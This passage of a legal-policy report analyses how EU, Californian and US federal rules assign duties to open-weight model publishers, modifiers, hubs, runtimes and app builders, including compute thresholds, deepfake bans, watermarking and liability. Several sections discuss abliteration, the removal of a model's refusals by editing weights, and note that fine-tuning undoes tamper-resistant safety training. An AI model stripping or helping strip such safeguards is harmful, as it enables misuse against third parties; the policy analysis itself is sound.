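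Xu and colleagues also want licence records stored inside the model file. If quantizers filled in GGUF's optional licence field and Ollama displayed it before the first answer, a publisher could more easily argue that someone who ran the model with a single command had notice of the terms.

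## How does European Union law divide duties along the chain?

A law applies whether or not the publisher's licence came with a quantized copy of a model. In the European Union the main one is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It has separate rules for models and for AI systems. A model is roughly what a publisher uploads, while a system also includes whatever lets people use the model, such as a chat interface. The "provider" of either is the organisation that develops it and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

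These categories fit hubs and runtimes badly, and other EU laws cover some of the gaps. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a package of amendments from July 2026, delayed parts of the AI Act and added a ban.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 17 February 2024 | Digital Services Act: rules for hosting services and platforms of every size class |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
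| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: the Commission's power to enforce those duties, and the duty to mark AI-generated content from new systems |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited security flaws |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: ban on systems that make sexual images without consent, and the marking duty for older systems |
| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive |
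| 2 August 2027 | AI Act: duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

### What a publisher owes

A publisher's duties depend mainly on how much computing went into training. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 8 billion weights, like Granite 4.2 8B, would pass that threshold after about 2 trillion tokens. A model that can only transcribe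 speech is not general-purpose, however much computing its training took.

The provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider based outside the EU has to appoint a representative there. Uploading a model to a public hub counts as placing it on the EU market, so these duties can apply to an American or Chinese provider. They cover only commercial activity, which can include giving a model away.

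The AI Act imposes duties concerning how a model responds to harmful requests only if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. A model of Granite's size would need about 200 trillion tokens of training to reach that threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but most models that fit on a laptop will fall below the threshold. For those models, the Act's rules for models don't require publishers to include any safety training.

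### What the open-source exemption waives

Publishers of openly licensed models below the systemic-risk level do not have to prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission reasons that a public model with public information about its design and use is already fairly transparent, but that publishing the weights reveals little about the training data.

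To qualify, a publisher must release the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet this test. A licence fails it by limiting use to research, as the one on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 does, or by requiring separate permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do above 700 million monthly users.

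Bans on harmful uses are harder to classify. In one paragraph of the guidelines, the Commission rules out all restrictions on use except requirements to give credit and to pass on the same terms. In another, it accepts safety terms that are proportionate and aimed at significant risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using a model to build weapons would probably qualify. OpenRAIL's ban on giving medical advice is less certain to, because it also covers many harmless uses.

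A publisher can also lose the exemption by taking payment for the model. The Commission treats a model as paid if it is free for academics but not for businesses, works only with paid support, or is offered solely on a site that charges or shows paid advertisements. A publisher can still sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free model.

The Commission treats a demand for personal data like a demand for money, unless the publisher uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing from it commercially. A publisher that gates downloads to verify who is getting a risky model can therefore keep the exemption, but one that passes users' contact details to its sales team could lose it.

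### Why it ends at systemic risk

Openness is a reason to waive transparency paperwork, but it does not make a dangerous model safer. A recital of the AI Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text) adds that the necessary measures may be harder to carry out after an open release. A provider must notify the Commission when a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold, and it cannot avoid that classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that safeguards manage the risk but do not remove it.

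The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, signatories should make their protections as robust to attacks such as fine-tuning as their release plans require. Its examples include filtering training data and holding back the weights at first, much as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

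That standard is demanding for an open-weight publisher because, as Casper and colleagues found, fine-tuning soon undoes even the best tamper-resistant training. A publisher whose model crossed the systemic-risk threshold would probably have to show that the model lacks the most dangerous abilities, or delay its release.

Publishers can decline to sign the code of practice, as Meta did, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The law still binds companies that don't sign. They have to show compliance in another way and can expect more questions from the regulator.

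### When modifying a model makes someone its provider

The AI Act does not specify when a person who changes somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties. In its guidelines, the Commission proposes that this person, whom it calls a downstream modifier, should normally become a provider only if the modification used more than one third of the computing that went into the original model.

If training a model with 70 billion weights took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the one-third threshold is 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1.4 millionths of the original training. The modifier would need about 2.4 trillion tokens, or 240,000 times as much text, to reach the threshold.

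Removing refusals (abliteration) or compressing the model (quantization) takes even less compute. The table gives rough estimates for the same model. The abliteration estimate assumes running 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each through the model, at two operations per weight per token, to find the internal pattern linked to refusals. The quantization estimate allows a generous 1,000 operations per weight.

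| Change | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's threshold | 10²⁴ | One third |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 millionths |
| Abliteration | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 5 billionths |
| Quantization | 7 × 10¹³ | 0.02 billionths |

An abliteration tool that repeated its work hundreds of times would still be far below the threshold. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold becomes one third of 10²³ operations, or one third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk. The fine-tuning in this example would have to be about 8,000 times larger to reach even the lower figure.

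Fine-tuners, quantizers and makers of unrestricted variants therefore usually have no duties as model providers. Many are also hobbyists with no commercial activity. Anyone who did qualify as a provider would have to document only their own changes and the data they used. If they had modified a systemic-risk model, they would also have the full safety duties.

The threshold still stands. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it, and the July 2026 amendments left the underlying rules alone.

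### Is computing the right test?

The Commission defends the test mainly by arguing that it spares ordinary developers. In its guidelines, it compares models to other products, which EU law treats as new only after important changes. The amount of computing used is also fairly easy to estimate, and a threshold set relative to the original model applies equally to large and small models. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

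There is a good practical case for exempting most modifiers from a provider's duties. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of derivative models, and most of their makers made changes no riskier than shrinking a file. Requiring a provider's paperwork from each of them would drive away volunteers, and regulators would learn little from it.

The threshold uses computing to measure how much somebody added to a model, so it misses the most worrying change, which is removing the model's refusals. Someone who does this deliberately would bear a large share of responsibility under the factors that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes weighing, such as knowledge and control.

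The guidelines could still cover such a person. Their test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indicator of that. The Commission could argue that abliterating a systemic-risk model has such an effect. But its FAQ presents the one-third figure as the test itself, and a modifier who relied on that would have a fair complaint. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

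The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the new risks from larger modifications. That implies that the provider should foresee the risks from smaller modifications, and any publisher of a popular model can expect someone to abliterate it. The publisher of a systemic-risk model has a duty to plan for abliteration, and can act only before release. The AI Act's rules for models give nobody that duty for smaller models.

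### What a hub has to do

The Commission's guidelines address hubs in only one example. If a company develops a general-purpose model and uploads it to a repository that another company hosts, the developer is the provider. Hugging Face therefore doesn't take on a provider's duties for Granite by storing it, but it has those duties for any general-purpose models it develops and releases itself.

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, a host is not liable for illegal material that users upload if it doesn't know about the material or acts quickly after learning of it. Governments cannot require a host to monitor everything it stores. But the host must let anyone report illegal content electronically, and a sufficiently precise report can count as knowledge.

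The host must also tell an uploader why it has removed or restricted something. Restriction includes lowering an item in search results, so Hugging Face should tell the uploader why it has "unranked" a model, even if it tells no one else. Platforms above a minimum size must handle complaints and publish figures on their moderation. They must also warn, and then suspend, users who frequently upload plainly illegal content. This duty could matter for the deepfake accounts that Transformer found still open on Hugging Face. Sites that admit minors, as Hugging Face does, must give them a high level of privacy and safety.

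These duties apply only if the content is illegal under EU or national law. No EU law bans a language model just because it never refuses requests. A model advertised for building ransomware is more likely to be illegal, since EU countries must criminalise supplying programs designed mainly for hacking when the supplier intends them to be used that way. A hub can usually leave a plain "abliterated" model up without breaching the Digital Services Act, so the hub's own rules determine whether it stays up.

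The heaviest duties, including regular assessments of the platform's risks to society, apply only to platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated.

### What a runtime's developers owe

A runtime is not a model, and by itself it is hardly an AI system. Ollama and LM Studio come closer to being AI systems because they also supply a chat window and help the user find a model. Their makers might count as providers of a system, in which case they would have the marking duties described below. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from most of its rules, but not from those duties, the bans or the rules for high-risk systems.

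The amended Act also requires a company that builds a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers about the information and help it needs. Openly licensed tools such as llama.cpp are exempt, but openly licensed general-purpose models are not. It is hard to see how a builder who downloads Granite without ever contacting IBM would meet this requirement.

The Cyber Resilience Act fits runtimes better. Companies that supply software commercially in the EU must meet its security requirements, which include secure default settings, a process for fixing flaws, and security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw have had to report it within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. The remaining duties start in December 2027.

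The law covers open-source software only if somebody supplies it commercially. An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use can be a "steward", with lighter duties and no risk of fines. Hugging Face employs the llama.cpp team, so it might be a steward, or a full manufacturer if it makes money from llama.cpp. LM Studio's desktop program is not open source, so its developer would have more trouble arguing that the law does not apply.

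SentinelLABS found servers that accept strangers' requests without a password, a problem the requirement for secure defaults could address. A manufacturer would have to justify letting its program listen on a public address without a key. The law covers only cybersecurity, so it will not make a runtime filter what a model writes, and a well-secured runtime would comply even when running an abliterated model.

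### What an application builder owes

A company that builds a model into an application and offers it in the EU is usually the provider of an AI system. It also becomes the model's provider if the publisher has clearly barred the model from the EU market and the company puts it into a product there anyway.

Most of a builder's duties depend on what the application is for. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and its provider will need a risk management process, technical documentation and human oversight. The July 2026 amendments delayed those rules until December 2027 because the technical standards were late. A company that adapts a general assistant for hiring takes on the same duties, even if the assistant's maker never intended that use.

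The marking duty applies much more widely. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as AI-generated in a form other software can read, as far as technically feasible. Chatbot providers must also make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. A company that publishes a deepfake must, as the deployer, disclose that it is one. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed a separate code of practice on marking by August.

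The duty to label AI output falls on the system's provider, not on a publisher that releases only weights. A builder who connects those weights to an interface has this duty whether or not the weights contain a watermark that survived quantization. Tse and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce such labels once people run models themselves. The law can still reach a company that sells a local image editor, but it has much less effect on someone who runs the same model from a command line.

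The Act could treat people who build an assistant only for themselves as providers, because it counts starting to use one's own system as putting it into service. Its exclusion for personal use covers only deployers' duties, so it does not clearly protect somebody who connects Granite to OpenClaw at home. A regulator would, however, have little reason to pursue such a person.

### The ban on sexual images made without consent

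Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The Commission's original proposal to amend the Act contained neither ban. The EU's member governments and its Parliament each added a version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

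A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended for this purpose, such as an app that undresses people in photographs. It can also break the ban by offering a general image editor that lacks reasonable safeguards, if anyone can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical modification. Most of the leading image-editing Spaces that AI Forensics tested could meet both conditions.

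The amendments make some allowance for open releases, though an open licence alone is not a defence. Their recitals list filtered training data and refusal training as possible safeguards, alongside the filters and abuse detection that a hosted service can run. When users get round these safeguards, the provider's response only has to be reasonable for the way it released the system.

It is less clear how the ban applies to files. The ban covers systems, and a LoRA that teaches an image model to produce nudes is only a component of one, so its maker might argue that the ban does not cover it. The publisher of the image model might argue that adding a LoRA is a significant technical modification, even though many programs let users do it in a few clicks. If both arguments succeeded, responsibility would fall on whoever supplied the program that combined the model and the LoRA. Techkoll's *EU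 förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The Commission therefore still has time to address this.

Using a system to make such images is also banned, but only for deployers. Because that term excludes personal, non-professional activity, the ban appears not to bind someone who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph for private purposes. Other laws may still apply to that person. A separate directive requires EU countries to make it a crime by June 2027 to publish sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm, and some national laws go further.

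### What the regulators have done so far

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. For the first year it could advise providers but not penalise them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order providers to change or withdraw them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests, some about security and others about copyright. The copyright requests especially targeted companies that had skipped voluntary talks or had not published a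 training summary. The open-source exemption does not waive the summary requirement, so an open-weight publisher could receive such a request too.

These requests are the main enforcement step reported so far. In September a Commission spokesperson warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was talking about incidents with hosted agents from OpenAI and other companies. Recalling an open-weight model could do little more than make the publisher take down its own repository.

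Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities enforce most of the rules for systems, including the ban and the marking duty when a builder uses another company's model. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight countries had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

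### Who pays when a model causes damage

The new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove.

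The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. If a commercial AI agent deleted a family's photographs because of a defect, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. A company that lost its customer records could not claim under the Directive.

Free and open-source software is exempt from liability for defects if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a volunteer who uploads quantized models. If a company builds the volunteer's file into a paid product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the file, so it has a reason to test the copy it ships.

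It is less certain whether the Directive covers a large publisher that gives its models away. Supplying software for money counts as commercial, and so does supplying it in exchange for personal data that the publisher uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. IBM charges nothing for Granite, but a court might decide that a business which sells related services is still acting commercially. Some open-weight licences also restrict use so much that the model might not count as free and open-source software. If the Directive does cover a publisher, a disclaimer in the licence won't protect it, because a contract can't exclude liability to an injured person.

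A modifier can become liable as a manufacturer by substantially changing a product and then supplying it commercially. The Commission's one-third test doesn't apply here, because its guidelines expressly exclude liability law. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change is substantial if it increases the risk and alters the product's performance or purpose in a way that the original maker did not foresee in its risk assessment. Removing a model's refusals could be a substantial change, even if it took little computing power. But a publisher that had carefully assessed the danger of abliteration would have foreseen the change, which might help the modifier's defence.

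Someone who connects Granite to OpenClaw at home has no seller to claim against for the finished assistant. If the assistant deleted their photographs, they would have to show that a commercially supplied part was defective. The supplier would probably reply that the user had given the assistant too much access.

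## How do American, Chinese and British rules divide duties along the chain?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Congress has passed none of its several bills on the most powerful models, so most duties that apply to open-weight models come from California. China mainly regulates the services and platforms that bring AI to the public. Britain relies largely on criminal law, including an offence aimed at the tools themselves.

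The table sorts the main American measures by whether they bind anyone yet.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who it binds or would bind |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Federal Take It Down Act | In force, with a removal duty since May 2026 | People who post sexual images without consent, and sites that host users' posts |
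| California's SB 942 | In force since August 2026 | Makers of widely used image, video and audio generators, and their licensees |
| California's AB 853 | Hosting duty starts on 1 January 2027 | Sites and applications that offer weights for download |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House of Representatives | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for the largest |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Developers of advanced models |
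| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers of frontier models |

### California's duty on sites that host weights

California's AB 853, passed in 2025, puts a duty directly on model hubs. It defines a hosting platform as a website or application that lets a California resident download the source code or weights of a generative AI system, paid or free, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The definition has no minimum size, so it clearly covers Hugging Face and Civitai and is broad enough to include Ollama's library, ModelScope or a quantizer's personal download page.

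From January, California bars hosting platforms from knowingly offering a system that fails to put certain disclosures in its output. The most important is a hidden mark in each file. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the mark must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and must be very hard to remove, as far as technically feasible. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that photographs and recordings can be powerful evidence, and that fakes, once fairly easy to detect, have become harder to spot.

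The disclosures under AB 853 apply to images, video and audio. A hub can therefore probably keep hosting text-only models such as Granite without checking anything, and an abliterated language model raises no issue under the law.

The law is harder to apply to image models, because it covers systems and a hub often holds only weights. Many image generators add their hidden mark in the surrounding software, which a local user can replace. A hub might have to remove most of the image models it hosts if it must judge the weights alone, but it has to do very little if it may assume that people will run them with the publisher's software. The allowance for what is technically feasible favours the lenient reading, since marks in the weights can disappear when someone quantizes or merges a model.

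It is also unclear whether the hub's duty covers models from small makers. SB 942, the law that AB 853 amends, requires disclosures only from providers with more than a million monthly users. A hobbyist's LoRA has far fewer, so its maker doesn't have to provide disclosures, but a hub might still be barred from hosting it. The California Legislature's summary of the bill, in *California AI Transparency Act*, refers to systems that do not place disclosures "pursuant to those provisions", which suggests the hub's duty goes no further than the provider's, though a court could disagree.

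The word "knowingly" means hubs don't have to search millions of repositories. It may also discourage them from asking useful questions, because not knowing the answers lowers their legal risk. If a hub required uploaders to declare whether an image model marks its output, it would learn of thousands of models that don't and would then have to remove them.

### A safeguard that the licence must carry

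SB 942 is meant to keep the hidden mark in place when one company licenses a system to another. AB 853 delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the system able to add the mark. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

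A provider that breaks these rules risks fines of up to $5,000 a day for each violation, according to Jones Day's *California Enacts AI Transparency Law Requiring Disclosures for AI Content* (2024). California's attorney general and local prosecutors can also ask a court to stop a licensee who keeps using the system after losing the licence. Publishers almost never sue to enforce ordinary use restrictions, but under this law a public authority can act even if the publisher would rather not test its licence in court.

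The mechanism works well between two companies that have signed a contract, but poorly for a public download. The MIT licence, for example, has no term about hidden marks and no way to end the permission when somebody removes one, so the publisher of a popular image model would need to release the weights under a different licence. Even the right terms may not bind a person who downloads a copy from a third party.

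The publisher also has no duty to look for offenders. It is most likely to discover people who openly publish altered versions on a hub, so the 96-hour rule may be more effective against uploaders than against private users.

California requires a term that forbids one kind of modification, and including it could disqualify a publisher from the EU's open-source exemption. The European Commission has not said whether the safety terms it accepts include a duty to preserve a hidden mark.

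California may still change the Act. Another bill concerning it, SB 1000, came before the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, whose analysis restates the licensing duty.

### What SB 53 asks of frontier publishers

SB 53 deals with catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons or a major cyberattack. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Models that fit on a laptop are far below SB 53's threshold.

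Much larger open-weight models may fall below the threshold too. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁴, operations, about 3% of the threshold. More recent models probably took more computation to train, but publishers rarely disclose enough to check.

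A developer above the threshold must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarize their risk assessments in the release report. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

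SB 53 treats releasing weights as one way of deploying a model. It doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model or require the publisher to make its safeguards resistant to fine-tuning. A company can comply by describing what it does, provided the description is true and the company follows its own framework.

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer, according to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack. To be a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves. A hobbyist who removes a frontier model's refusals has not, so they are not a frontier developer even though the model's original training exceeded the threshold. The EU's one-third test excludes such modifiers in much the same way.

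Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. One of the main bills in Congress already borrows much of SB 53's structure.

### How the FRONTIER Act treats released weights

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but covers release and later modification in more detail than SB 53 does.

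"Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify, copy or combine with other software, so releasing open weights counts as deployment. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on the model's uses, restrictions and catastrophic-risk assessments by the time of release. Releasing the weights of a model previously available only as a hosted service counts as a "substantial modification" when it requires a new risk assessment. A company that released a hosted model first and the weights 11 days later, as Z.AI did, would therefore need a second report if its model was large enough.

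The FRONTIER Act also limits a defence that open-weight publishers often use, that their model adds little to the danger from existing open models. This was part of OpenAI's argument when it released gpt-oss. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people could get it "from a source other than a foundation model". A publisher therefore could not exclude a weapons recipe from its assessment just because DeepSeek's model would supply the same one.

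Further duties depend on the developer's size. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, again counting affiliates. It would have to register, publish a risk framework and hire an auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. A lab that gives its models away could qualify as large with little revenue, whereas SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

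The official in charge could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This is an odd choice when training keeps getting more efficient, a trend the bill requires the official to consider. A smaller model that became dangerous through better training would stay outside the law until Congress amended it, whereas the European Commission can designate such a model.

### An emergency order and the copies

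The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply only to particular channels of access, such as stopping downloads while leaving a monitored hosted version running. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

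An order restricting a model would also apply to the model's derivatives unless the order said otherwise. The text names fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, quantization, pruning and merging, and it also covers models later trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. A renamed 4-bit GGUF copy would still legally count as the restricted model, however little computing it took to make.

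But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. Federal courts use nearly the same words for injunctions, which reach people who help the named party but generally not strangers acting independently. Hugging Face might have to disable the publisher's own repository once it had notice, because it would be helping the publisher distribute the model. A quantizer who had made a copy months earlier without contacting the publisher would have a good argument that the order didn't apply to them, and someone who had already downloaded the file would have a better one.

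The order would therefore apply to the copies but not to most of the people who hold them. Congress could close part of this gap by naming hubs and uploaders in the bill. It could do little about copies on private computers, and a 90-day suspension has limited value once the weights have been released.

The bill also does not treat removing a safeguard as an incident in itself. Developers would have to report unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights. But an MIT licence authorises anyone to modify them, so abliterating a model released under that licence (editing its weights to stop it refusing requests) would probably not count.

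### The other federal proposals

The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill, defined "developer" more broadly. It included anyone who substantially modifies an advanced system for use in commerce, and it expressly counted an open-source release as deployment. Under that definition, a company that heavily retrained a frontier model could owe duties of its own. Whether abliteration is "substantial" would depend on whether it is judged by its effect or by the work involved, a choice that also poses a problem in the EU's guidelines.

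Senators were negotiating another bill in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. An open-weight publisher's responsibility would depend largely on whether that includes harm done with an altered copy. Publishers would struggle to argue that they could not foresee abliteration, but they could argue that the person who removed the safeguards, and the one who then used the model, broke the causal link between the release and the harm.

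The SAFE AI Act is more ambitious. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority over dangerous models, but does not mention open weights separately.

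*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft as the toughest of the current bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before release suits open-weight models because nobody can recall them later. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Open-weight publishers would want to know how much modification it takes before a model stops being "theirs", which matters much less to companies that host their own models.

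Hashim and colleagues think the draft's main problem is its timing. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a British government estimate from July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. If that gap holds, open models would match the hacking ability of today's best closed models within seven months, less than half the wait for the testing rules.

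Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would license advanced models like drugs, requiring approval before anyone releases one. It would use outside verifiers instead of government testers. The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on outside verifiers and, according to Hashim and colleagues, sets no binding safety standards.

All these bills concentrate on developers. An approval rule could keep a dangerous model off the hubs, which would protect everyone further down the chain. But an American licence requirement is hard to enforce against a publisher in Beijing. In that case, those within reach of American law are the American hub, the companies that use the model and the users.

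### Would federal law replace California's?

Congress can override state laws, but the AI bills have moved away from doing so over 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft from Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year block on state laws about AI development. The July text of the FRONTIER Act was narrower and would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as its targets.

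That clause would probably have left AB 853 alone, because hidden marks in images have little to do with catastrophic risk. It also preserved state laws on how people deploy and use AI. The Senate draft that Stan described would have overridden state AI laws too. By December, Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main bills would pre-empt stronger state rules. But Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and pre-emption could return in exchange for Republican votes.

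President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's rules apply unless a judge blocks them or Congress replaces them.

### The immunity for hosting other people's content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute from 1996, may do more to protect hubs than any of the new bills. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. It does not protect against federal criminal charges or most intellectual property claims.

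Model weights are information that Hugging Face's users provide. So if the victim of a crime committed with an abliterated model sued the hub for hosting it, Hugging Face would have a strong Section 230 defence, even if it had known about the model. Under EU law, by contrast, a host that learns of illegal material must act quickly to keep its protection. Section 230 also protects removal, so an American hub can take down Audnai's models or leave them up with little legal risk.

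The protection is weaker for other parts of the chain:

| Actor | Position under Section 230 |
|---|---|
| Publisher | No protection for its own model |
| Quantizer or modifier | Doubtful, because it helped create the file it shares |
| Hub that stores users' files | Probably protected |
| Hub or library that packages models itself | Weaker, because the package is partly its own work |
| Hub that runs a model for visitors | Unsettled, because its own computers produce the output |

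At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside Section 230 immunity. The Court did not decide the point. If he was right, Hugging Face takes on more legal risk by running an image editor in a Space than by offering the same editor's weights for download.

Section 230 could also override AB 853. In August 2025, a federal judge in California used it to strike down a state law that required large platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes. AB 853 similarly restricts what a host may make available. California could answer that it is regulating a product feature rather than punishing a publisher for someone else's message. A federal appeals court accepted a comparable argument in 2019, when it upheld a Santa Monica ordinance that barred rental sites from taking bookings for unregistered homes. But that ordinance did not require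 the sites to remove listings, while a hub could obey AB 853 only by taking down a noncompliant model or persuading its maker to change it. The hub seems to have the better argument, though no court has ruled.

Congress has imposed duties on some hosts. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required sites that mainly host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. This could help someone depicted in a sample image on a model's page, but the requirement doesn't cover the LoRA used to make the image, because a LoRA is a file of numbers rather than an image.

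### Are weights protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech, and it could limit the power of Congress or a state to stop publishers and hubs from releasing model weights. Courts have not decided whether it covers weights, and the closest cases concern computer code.

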